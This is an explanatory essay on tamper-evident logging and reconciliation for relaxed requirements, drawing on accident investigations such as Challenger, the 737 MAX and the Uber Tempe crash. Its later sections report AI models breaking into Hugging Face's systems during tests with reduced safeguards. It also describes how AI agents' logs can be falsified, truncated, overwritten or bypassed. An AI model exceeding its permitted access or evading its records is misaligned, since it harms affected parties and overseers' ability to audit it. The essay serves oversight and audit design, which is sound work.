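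The engineer can move the branch back to the first commit with a forced push (`git push --force`). This removes the slack from the visible history, and the signature on the remaining commit is still valid because that commit hasn't changed. The server may keep the abandoned commits for a while, but routine clean-up eventually deletes them.

The engineer could also rewrite commits in the middle of the history. Signatures offer more protection here, because he can't reproduce a colleague's signature on the later commits that he has to recreate. He can still re-sign his own commits, and he can give them any date, because Git takes the date from the committer's computer.

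A colleague who had copied the repository before the forced push would still have all three commits, and Git would report a forced update the next time she fetched changes. Her copy plays the same role as the regulator's note of `e07b…`. Hosting services can also block forced pushes to chosen branches, but an administrator can turn that protection off.

| | Git with signed commits | Transparency log with outside checkpoints |
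|---|---|---|
| Changing an old entry | Changes every later identifier | Breaks the consistency proof |
| Removing the latest entries | Leaves the remaining signatures valid | Breaks the consistency proof, if a checkpoint covers them |
| Evidence held by others | Copies of the repository, if anyone made them | Checkpoints and receipts |
| Checking old against new | Needs the commits in between | Needs a few hashes |
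| Date of an entry | Set by the author's computer | Set by the service |
| Full text of the specification | Kept | Often only a hash |

Git and a transparency log work well together because Git keeps the files, while the log may hold only their hashes. At each release, and whenever someone adds or removes slack, the team can register the commit's identifier with a transparency service it doesn't control. An investigator can use Git to check whether the registered commit is still in the main branch's history. In the example, the commit that added the slack would have a receipt but would be missing from the branch. If the team uses Git's older hash function, SHA-1, it should also register a SHA-256 hash of the files, because in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

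## What does a tamper-evident log miss, and what does it cost to close the gaps?

A log with outside checkpoints would expose an employee who changed the satellite's 97 degrees to 89. It would not detect the error if the filter had originally written 89 or had written nothing. Entries can also be lost before the next checkpoint if an intruder cuts off the end of the file, the operator restores an old backup or the power fails. An operator can also show its regulator and its insurer different logs, each with valid proofs.

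### Relaxations that nobody logged

Suppose the satellite used its slack four times on Tuesday but logged only three. The hash chain is still valid, because the fourth use never went into it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that no amount of sealing can reveal the omission, since signatures and checkpoints cover only the entries that the operator submits. The proof compares a day with three uses, all permitted and logged, to a day that also had a fourth use that nobody permitted or logged. Both days leave the same log, so a reader who has only the log and concludes that every use had permission will be wrong about the second day.

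The remedy is reconciliation, or comparing the log with a record that somebody else wrote. In Zhao's constructed example, an AI agent's valid, signed and hash-chained log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, delivered four. The comparison has to go in both directions, because an event in the outside record with no log entry points to an omission, while a log entry with no matching event may be false.

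A specification pipeline already produces much of the material for such a comparison:

| Relaxation | Independent evidence | Sign of a missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Slack in the satellite's filter | Solver output saved by a separate process; attitude telemetry received on the ground | Slack in use, or the antenna past 90 degrees, with no run-time record |
| Unproved step | Assumption list from a rebuild on a machine the proof's authors don't control | An assumption with no permission |
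| Timeout counted as a pass | The solver's raw answers | `unknown` with no entry |
| Edited limit | Hash of the settings the filter has loaded | A specification version that nobody registered |

Telemetry is the most independent of these but the least precise, because the satellite can use slack while its antenna is still in range. To catch this, an engineer on the ground has to replay each step and compare the result with the command the wheels received. Solver output is more precise, but if the filter's code writes both the output and the log, one bug can remove the event from both.

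The best test of reconciliation so far is in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied the harness, the software that runs an AI coding agent and records what it did. The researchers kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, and of what the agent did to its environment. They then removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of 66 records. A program compared the records with the ledger, using rules fixed before the records existed, and flagged 64 of the 66 and none of 84 unaltered records. It flagged 109 of 115 altered records in five formats.

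Readers without the ledger did much worse on a different set of records. One of the better AI models flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the clean ones. Human annotators, by majority vote of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the clean ones. The records came from coding tasks and the alterations were small and deliberate, so these rates may not carry over to solver logs. Still, the result favours mechanical comparison over careful reading.

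Reconciliation can disprove the claim that every use of slack had permission more easily than it can support it. A single unpermitted use disproves the claim, provided the permission log is complete. To support the claim, the operator needs records that would have revealed any exception. If the permission log for the week in question is gone, Zhao would call the claim undecidable and have the auditor name the missing record, because a use with no permission on file may still have been permitted.

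### Making silence visible

A log can expose some omissions without a second record if its entries are numbered consecutively. If entry 4,119 follows entry 4,117, entry 4,118 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent AI systems, captures events at five points, including model calls and tool calls, and numbers the entries in each channel separately. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses consecutive numbers in a kernel that records agents' actions on personal computers and handles about 400 actions a second.

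Numbering counts only the entries that the software started to write. If a programmer forgot to call the logger when the solver uses slack, no number is missing. The team can close this gap by requiring an entry whether or not a requirement was relaxed. The satellite's filter would then write "no relaxation" for each step without slack, and an hour without entries would leave 3,600 steps unaccounted for. To save space, it could write one entry a minute, or 1,440 a day, with the number of steps and the largest slack. A build script could also write an entry for each approved requirement, recording either "enforced as written" or the identifier of a permission.

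The filter can still falsely record "no relaxation". But an investigator can test a signed statement against telemetry, and a false one is harder to excuse than a missing entry.

It is harder to detect when people bypass the tools. An engineer who runs the prover by hand with weaker options, then copies the program to the satellite, uses up no numbers and creates no log entries. The release system can refuse any program that lacks a full set of build entries, so the engineer would have to bypass that system too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a detailed recorder for AI agents but lists completeness as an explicit non-goal, because an action that goes around the recorder leaves no event. The paper suggests running the recorder's gateway in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but a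 stolen hardware key or an unmonitored channel would still defeat this protection.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes records that are "complete by construction" for every decision, but these records can only be complete for decisions that pass through the architecture.

### Entries that were false from the start

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain helps when the software writing the log falsifies it. They added a chain to the coding harness aider and made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence that the model had never produced, but the chain verified in all 28.

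If the satellite's filter writes 89 degrees because of a faulty sensor, the log will preserve the wrong value. A second measurement can expose the error, and a second record can likewise expose some false claims of authority. One of the emails in Zhao's example had a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions had none for that recipient and attachment. Zhao concludes that the email broke the firm's policy, provided the server's log is complete. An entry naming the wrong approver, like the build server's, would fail the same check if the operator kept approvals in a separate system.

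Other fields in the log cannot be checked against an outside record. No such record can show that the stated reason for a permission was the real one, or that the safety lead understood what she signed.

Publishing the log helps here, as it does with web certificates, if someone who can recognize a false entry is watching. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a public log of packages for the Go programming language, where an attacker can't hide the entry for a malicious release. Similarly, the satellite's safety lead could receive a notice of every permission registered in her name, including the 45-degree one from when she was on leave.

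### Entries cut off the end

If someone deletes the last entry of a hash chain, the rest still verifies. Bindschaedler and colleagues demonstrated this on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an event at each of ten positions, and the hash chain alone caught nine of the changes. It missed the change to the final event because there was no later event to reveal it. Committing each batch of 100 events to a Merkle root caught all ten. After an intruder has taken over the machine, detecting a shortened log also depends on a copy kept elsewhere.

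Logs with secret keys can have the same weakness. Some keep a running tag, a short code that depends on every entry so far. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that an older system, KennyLoggings, stores each tag unencrypted beside its entry. An intruder can delete the last ten entries and restore the tag of the last remaining entry as the current one, and the shortened log then passes verification.

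Their own system, Nitro, keeps the current tag in memory and saves only occasional copies, each encrypted with a value that it then overwrites. The intruder can see the old copies but can't decrypt them. He can still wipe the whole disk. The auditor would notice but couldn't recover the entries, so the satellite has to send them to the ground regularly.

### Old copies and split histories

Suppose an operator restores its log server on Monday from Friday's backup. Every signature and hash in the restored log is valid, but the record of a solver failure over the weekend is gone. A regulator with a checkpoint from Sunday would detect the rollback, but a new reader wouldn't. The operator could also keep sending the regulator Friday's checkpoint and claim that nothing has happened since. Readers can prevent this by rejecting checkpoints above a certain age, using a timestamp the operator doesn't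 control. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda left this check out of his first version and needed 15 more lines of code to add it.

An operator can also equivocate by keeping two logs at once. The insurer's log includes the solver failure, and the regulator's omits it. Each log stays consistent with its own earlier versions as it grows, so neither reader can detect the discrepancy alone.

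A witness is an independent party that prevents this by checking each new checkpoint against the last one it stored. The operator sends it the new checkpoint with a proof that the new log extends the previous one. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the checkpoint and countersigns it. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough countersignatures. A witness is cheap to run because it stores one checkpoint per log and never examines the entries, but this also means it will countersign a log that has omissions or false statements.

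Operators used to have to find their own witnesses. Valsorda's public directory of encryption keys instead used the Witness Network, a list of logs that participating witnesses load automatically. He chose three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and his own organisation, Geomys, and required two of them to countersign. This took 43 lines of code and adds less than a second to each checkpoint. The log was on the network's testing list, so the example shows how easy the setup is but not how reliable it will be over years.

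Sigsum, another transparency-log project, has updated its witness software so that it can load such a central list. Google's log of software for its Pixel phones also uses witnesses. An example checkpoint on pkg.go.dev, for a log of 611 entries, has countersignatures from two Armored Witnesses, hardware devices built only for witnessing.

If one reader sees *a* countersignatures and another sees *b*, out of *n* witnesses, the two groups share at least *a* + *b* − *n* members. To show the readers different histories, the operator needs every shared member to countersign both. Under a two-of-three rule, there may be only one shared member. Google and Geomys could countersign the insurer's version while Mullvad and Geomys countersigned the regulator's, so only Geomys would have to be dishonest, and Geomys also runs the directory. A satellite operator that copied this arrangement should therefore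 leave its own witness out of the count, or its readers should demand all three. Valsorda similarly advises that if ordinary users accept any 3 of 10 witnesses, the people who monitor the log should see countersignatures from at least 8.

A rule that requires several logs can fail if the software miscounts them. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, versions of the sigstore-go library before 1.2.0 could let one compromised log satisfy such a rule.

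Anchoring is the alternative for parties who can't agree on a witness. The operator publishes each root somewhere that neither side controls, such as a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues created a forked log at ten positions. Without anchoring they detected none of the forks, and with it they detected all ten. They measured the computing cost on a test network and projected the fees for 100,000 events:

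| Events per anchor | Exposed period at one event per second | Ethereum's main chain | A cheaper network built on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Anchoring the satellite's log once every 100 entries would cost about $2 a day on the cheaper network, at one entry per second. That estimate assumes particular prices, and entries stay exposed for longer if the network is down or the operator delays an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect a transparency log or a timestamping service to be cheaper and simpler where the parties already trust the same auditor.

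### Records lost in a crash

Tamper evidence doesn't protect an entry that was still in memory when the power failed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) starts from the choice of when to save the record. If a system lets an action go ahead first, a crash before the save destroys the evidence. If it saves the record first, the action has to wait for the disk.

Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks requests to an AI system against a policy and logs each decision. It replaced an earlier version whose published performance claims the released code did not reproduce. The caller chooses one of three write modes:

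- **Buffered:** the program hands the record to the operating system and continues. Its signed receipt includes the statement `durable=false`.
- **Data sync:** the program waits until the operating system reports that the record's data is on the storage device, then returns `durable=true`.
- **Full sync:** the program also waits for the file's metadata.

Only one request at a time can take the next sequence number and write its record. If a write fails, the program stops, because continuing would leave a gap. After a crash, it discards an incomplete final record, but it will not open a log if a complete record is damaged or a sequence number is missing.

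The experiment ran on one Apple M4 Pro computer. It compared the three modes with a version that checked the policy but logged nothing, using 1, 4 or 8 parallel workers and prompts of 128, 2,048 or 16,384 bytes. With 20 repetitions of each combination, that made 720 runs, in random order, of 1,000 measured requests each. With four workers and 2,048-byte prompts, the median results were:

| Mode | Median latency | Latency that 99% of requests stay within | Requests per second |
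|---|---|---|---|
| No logging | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Data sync | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Full sync | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made logging about 112 times slower. Adding workers didn't increase throughput in the synchronised modes, which stayed near 243 requests per second because each worker had to wait its turn. The median wait rose from about 4 ms with one worker to 16 ms with four and 32 ms with eight. During recovery, the program took just under a second to reopen, check and sort a log of 100,000 records.

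One author ran this test on one machine, with a single toy policy that matched text patterns. Each worker sent its next request only after the previous one had finished, so the test doesn't show what happens when requests pile up. Data sync and full sync were almost equally fast, but Beshane doesn't claim they would be on other hardware. The benchmark measured speed and didn't test whether a "durable" record survives a power cut, which depends on the operating system and the storage device behaving as documented. Beshane also excludes rollback, split histories and calls that bypass the policy check.

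The numbers will differ on a satellite's flash memory, but the trade-off will remain. A filter that runs once per second could wait 16 ms. A drone's controller that runs 400 times per second has 2.5 ms for each step, which is less than even the single-worker wait. It could buffer its entries and synchronise once a second, but a crash could then destroy up to a second of entries, the ones an investigator will want most. Permissions are easier, since the safety lead signs few of them and can wait for the disk each time.

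Nitro addresses a different kind of loss, in which the logger can't keep up and discards entries. In seven stress tests that Zhao and colleagues ran on a 36-core Linux machine, an earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, lost between 31 and 98 per cent of its log data, while Nitro lost between 0 and 2.2 per cent. Nitro signs each entry immediately, with a separate key for every core, but moves entries out of memory in batches. In the tested configuration, one buffer empties every 200 ms and the next every second. A sudden power cut could therefore destroy roughly the last second of entries, although Zhao and colleagues did not test that. A controller's log needs both speed like Nitro's and durability like RuntimeGuard's.

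### Every step, or only the episode?

A controller may use slack at every time step for a while, and the team has to decide how much of that to log. Take one that runs 100 times per second and uses slack for eight seconds:

| What the controller logs | Entries | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 800 | Nothing about the slack, unless the logger falls behind |
| Start, peak and end | 3 | Everything between those moments |
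| A summary at the end | 1 | The whole episode, if the controller crashes during it |

Logging the start, peak and end of an episode is enough to check most permissions, because these entries give the duration and the largest relaxation, but they don't give the total. One episode might stay at its peak for a hundredth of a second and another for seven seconds, and both would leave the same three entries. For a motor that overheats, the first might be harmless and the second might cause a fire. An engineer could also replay only the three logged steps out of 800, so the log might not establish whether the relaxation was forced throughout.

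When the controller has time, it is worth having it wait until the start entry is written to disk. If the power then fails, a start entry with no end entry shows that the requirement was relaxed at that moment.

When slack switches on and off rapidly, logging by episode can take more entries than logging every step, because an episode one step long would need three entries instead of one. The team can merge episodes separated by less than, say, half a second. That merging rule affects what a reader can learn from the log, so it belongs in the specification version alongside the logging threshold.

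Automatic filtering of duplicates has a similar drawback. Nitro-R, a variant of Nitro, drops repeated events within a one-second window and removed about 88 per cent of redundant entries in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may make timing less precise and recommend the unfiltered version for critical infrastructure. If the controller's slack stayed constant, such a filter could reduce 100 identical entries to one, and a reader couldn't tell whether that slack lasted for a single step or a full second.

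A reasonable compromise is to log the three entries, keep the full trace of each episode in ordinary storage, and put the trace's hash in the end entry. Investigators can then verify the trace if it still exists.

### Storage, secrecy and deletion

Storage is the smallest of these overheads. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so recording one event per second takes about 44 megabytes a day.

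Keeping the records confidential takes more design. A relaxation record may reveal a weakness in a product or the name of an employee. Logging only a hash of the record conceals little if the reader can guess the contents. Someone who suspects that the approver was one of five people can hash all five names and compare. Valsorda solved this for the email addresses in a directory by using a keyed function whose output only the directory's operator can compute but anyone can check.

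Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys. The operator can also delete data by destroying keys, without breaking the hash tree. But the recorder derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key too. Whether this satisfies privacy law depends on the jurisdiction. Deletion can also look like concealment, because a reader who finds a hash with no text can't tell whether the operator erased the text properly, lost it or is withholding it.

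### Does cryptography protect the least likely failure?

An engineer might object that most missing records were never made, so hash trees and witnesses protect against rare tampering but not against the common failure. The evidence supports much of this. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, as released. In 19 of 28 runs, with no attacker involved, it saved a record that lacked tool calls the model had made, because the harness had rejected a reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. QuickLog2's losses came from overload, and the silent relaxations in solvers and control toolboxes come from defaults. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts the literature's focus on making logs immutable with its own question of whether the log stays complete and fast under load.

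The objection is right that a team with money for one improvement should connect its solvers and build scripts to the log and find a second writer before it looks for witnesses.

But tampering is rare overall partly because most records never matter to anyone. After an accident, the few records that do matter are held by people with a strong reason to change them. Reconciliation also depends on both records staying fixed. An operator who can edit the filter's log and the solver's output the day after the satellite is lost can make them agree. An agent that writes its own log may need no special skill to alter it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. An agent with permission to edit the specification may well have permission to edit that file too.

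## What have records of relaxed requirements established after accidents?

After an accident, investigators can use the record of a relaxed requirement to reconstruct the order of events, show who knew about the relaxation, test whether it caused the harm, find other systems with the same relaxation, and correct the rule that allowed it. These uses need different information. A complete list of times, for example, gives the order of events but may not show who read the entries. Investigations of two aerospace disasters, a fatal car crash and a computer intrusion show how far real records have supported these uses.

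### Challenger: one constraint and seven launches

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two segments of its right-hand booster rocket. These were called field joints because workers closed them at the launch site. Each was sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as a backup.

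A 1977 programme document required shuttle subsystems such as the booster joint to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. In 1982, tests persuaded managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, that pressure in the motor could open the joint so far that the secondary ring would stop sealing. They reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, days before the next launch, a headquarters official signed a waiver of the 1977 requirement. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reported in 1986 that several managers had still expected the secondary ring to work unless the parts' dimensions combined badly. Neither the waiver nor the list of critical items mentions that belief. The record therefore establishes that NASA formally waived the requirement for a backup, but not how much protection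 the managers thought they were giving up.

A second relaxation began in June 1985, when engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight, a different joint near the bottom of the booster, and found that its primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches, past the 0.090-inch maximum in the engineers' model, and had also damaged the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint applies until engineers resolve the problem or have sufficient reason to expect that it won't occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for each flight that followed, and six shuttle flights launched under those waivers and returned.

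The paperwork for the seventh flight, Challenger's, is different:

| Date | Entry or event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 1985 | Thiokol, which made the boosters, asks Marshall to close the O-ring problems, though it is still working on them |
| 18 December | Marshall's problem reports show "contractor closure received" |
| 15 January 1986 | Headquarters reviews Challenger's readiness, with nothing about O-rings in the papers |
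| 23 January | The problem reports show "problem is considered closed" |
| 28 January | Launch |

Mulloy testified that the staff who ran the tracking system had closed the problem in error and that the constraint still applied. Because the system showed the problem as closed, he said, it didn't come up at Challenger's review and nobody signed a waiver. That explanation is in some doubt because the entry that closed the problem came eight days after the headquarters review, although staff may already have treated the December entry as a closure. A Thiokol engineer told the chairman that he had proposed closing the problem, which his company hadn't solved, because he was asked to.

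Mulloy's six earlier waivers were on record, but the people who decided to launch didn't know about them. Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, had not heard of the launch constraint either. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-rings and that the review papers would show this. The Presidential Commission went through several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews and found no mention of the problem.

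Records were less conclusive about what Thiokol knew. Its witnesses said they hadn't known of the constraint, but the company's letters cited the number of the problem report that contained it. The letters show that the company had the report's number, but they don't establish whether any of the witnesses had opened the report.

Summaries also left out information. In February 1985 Marshall's managers received an 18-page briefing that linked cold weather to gas leaking past the O-rings, but headquarters received a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. Marshall also didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so erosion never entered the anomaly log that Aldrich's office reviewed. A manager who found the constraint might still have drawn the wrong conclusion, because Marshall had recorded it against the nozzle joint. The joint that failed was a field joint, and Marshall's report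 on the field joints contained no constraint.

### How an accepted deviation becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of these waivers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she called the process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers and engineers followed NASA's procedures, which provided for waivers, and didn't knowingly break rules to stay on schedule. Each time a sign of danger appeared, they formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. Each safe return became part of the evidence for accepting the next deviation.

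The engineers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. Once erosion appeared, they calculated that it could reach 0.090 inches at most, and they showed in a test that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. They approved flights on that margin of about 5 per cent. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared this to Russian roulette and said that people lower their standards because they "got away with it last time".

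Vaughan and the Presidential Commission drew different lessons from the waivers. The Commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of flight safety, and it criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally. Stricter enforcement of the reporting rules should help if that is the whole explanation. But if Vaughan is right, the danger can grow even when every waiver is validly signed and sincerely justified. To counter this, each new permission should state the original requirement, the number of earlier permissions and the largest deviation so far, because a reader who compares each deviation only with the previous one will see only small steps.

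People can also miss a pattern by studying only the failures. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw nothing irregular between 53 and 75°F. They left out the undamaged flights. Across all flights, damage had occurred on 3 of 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F. Besides exposing omissions, routine "no relaxation" entries therefore let investigators calculate how often trouble occurs under given conditions.

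### The 737 MAX: a change that didn't reach the assessors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when sensors measured both a steep angle between the wing and the airflow and a high g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and dropped the g-force condition, which meant that one faulty angle sensor could trigger it.

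Boeing had thus loosened two limits that directly affected how much harm a fault could do. A change like this should go back to the safety assessment, as a derived requirement does. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who approve the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they didn't.

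The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities took part, found in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents. No single document described MCAS's new powers to the people who had to assess them, and the information was spread across so many documents that reviewers had difficulty judging whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The failure at Marshall was different because Mulloy's waivers were explicit entries, but senior managers didn't see them.

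A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept this in internal documents and didn't pass it to the FAA.

Investigators couldn't tell from the certification files why the information had gone no further, so they had to look for the reason in interviews and private messages. A missing submission may result from concealment, a belief that the change was minor, or confusion about who should update a document. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

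### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software and an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the most precise account of any of these cases.

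Several protections were absent or weaker than they might have been:

- Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.
- Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and the braking could build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second.
- When avoiding a collision needed more than that, the software held back for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During this time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over.
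- If a collision was still unavoidable within those limits after the second had passed, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gently. It didn't brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Whether these count as relaxations depends on the approved text. According to Uber, it kept on every system required by federal safety standards, so it hadn't departed from them. The clearest baseline is the factory-built Volvo, which had emergency braking that the test vehicle lacked while driving itself.

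The vehicle's data show what happened next. Lidar, in the table, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
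| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not in the SUV's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, directly in the SUV's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Action suppression ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily towards the SUV's lane.

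The NTSB compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's control modules, which had separately recorded the vehicle's movements, and found the two sources consistent. The operator said that she had been attending to the software's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

Because of a slight communication delay, investigators couldn't tell whether the gentle slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel. Volvo's safety module had recorded nothing about its emergency braking because that system was off, so Volvo had to simulate what the system would have done.

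### The Hugging Face intrusion: records on both sides

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The relaxed requirements were the models' safeguards, which OpenAI says were "reduced" during cybersecurity evaluations.

Hugging Face's records were good enough to reconstruct the intrusion but not to identify its source. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, which was running the test, had the information that linked the events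 to a model.

Even then, OpenAI took time to identify the main cause. In July it attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. By August it had concluded that the main cause was an internal research model.

Investigators also had records from before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 has a section on relevant activity in May and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the findings by saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Activity logs can show what a reader could have noticed in May, but investigators would also need the alerts the system sent, the names of people who opened them, and any replies to show who did notice.

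In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach also mentions an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Logs of this kind are better evidence of what agents did than of why they did it. Like Mulloy's testimony about his reasons, an AI agent's messages are evidence of its reasons but not a direct record of them.

### Would the requirement have prevented the harm?

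Six shuttles returned safely while Mulloy was waiving the constraint, so the waivers alone don't explain the loss of the seventh. To test whether relaxing a requirement caused an accident, an investigator needs a counterfactual replay, which repeats the event with the original requirement in force and everything else unchanged.

Let *S* be the approved specification and *S′* the relaxed one, let *x* be the system's state at the start, and let *w* stand for everything outside its control, such as weather and other people. The relaxation made the difference in this event if

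harm(S′, x, w) = 1 and harm(S, x, w) = 0,

where 1 means that the harm occurs and 0 that it doesn't. The accident supplies the first result, but only a replay can supply the second. If the harm occurs under both specifications, restoring the requirement would not have been enough.

A replay should start with the relaxed specification, *S′*. The investigator runs it on the logged inputs and compares its commands with the ones the system sent. If they differ, the replay is leaving something out, and its result for the original specification, *S*, can't be trusted either. Otherwise, the investigator runs *S* from the same moment. Once *S* produces a different command, the vehicle follows a different path, and the logged camera images no longer match what it would have seen. From then on, a simulator has to supply the inputs, and someone has to make assumptions about how people would have reacted.

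Volvo applied this method to the Tempe crash, simulating 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. In 17 of them, emergency braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact slowed the SUV enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the SUV hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo chose the variations instead of drawing them at random, so 17 out of 20 isn't an estimate of her chance of survival. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors. Volvo's pedestrian function worked at speeds up to 43 mph, but the SUV was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so the result may depend on how strictly the real system applies that limit.

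The published speeds also allow a rough test of Uber's own settings. When the software recognised the emergency, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The local police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road.

| Change from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| None | Impact at 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within both of Uber's limits | Impact at 31 to 35 mph |
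| Brake at once at 7 m/s², with no limit on how fast braking builds up | Impact at 17 mph |
| Brake at once at 0.92 g | Stop about 1.5 metres short |

This arithmetic is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the time that real brakes take to respond, but it shows why an investigator has to test relaxations both separately and together. Removing only the one-second delay would have made the alert and the gentle slowdown start earlier, but the software still would not have braked hard for a collision it couldn't avoid. The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered a great deal, although the delay is easier to notice in the timeline. A replay that began at 5.6 seconds, with software that remembered the pedestrian's earlier positions, might produce a different result.

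The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that disabling Volvo's systems had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk. These findings are compatible with the simulation, because either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes could have prevented the death. A replay can therefore show that an accident would not have happened without a relaxed requirement, but this does not show that the relaxation was the only cause.

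For Challenger, the effect of enforcing a waived requirement would have depended on which requirement it was. If Mulloy had enforced the 1985 constraint literally, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground that morning. But engineers could have satisfied that constraint by solving only the nozzle problem, which would have left the field joint just as vulnerable to cold. Enforcing the 1977 requirement would have forced them to give the field joint a working backup. The 1983 waiver of that requirement is therefore more closely connected to the physical failure than the better-known waivers of 1985.

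Managers might also have decided differently if they had known about the constraint. Thomas testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' concern. His answer is plausible, but it can't be tested, because he gave it after the accident, when he already knew the outcome.

For a replay, an organisation has to store:

- the system's state at a moment well before the event, and every later input with its time of arrival;
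- both specification versions in a form that can run, since software can't enforce a sentence;
- the exact software, solver or model, with its settings and any random seeds;
- the commands the system sent, for checking the replay;
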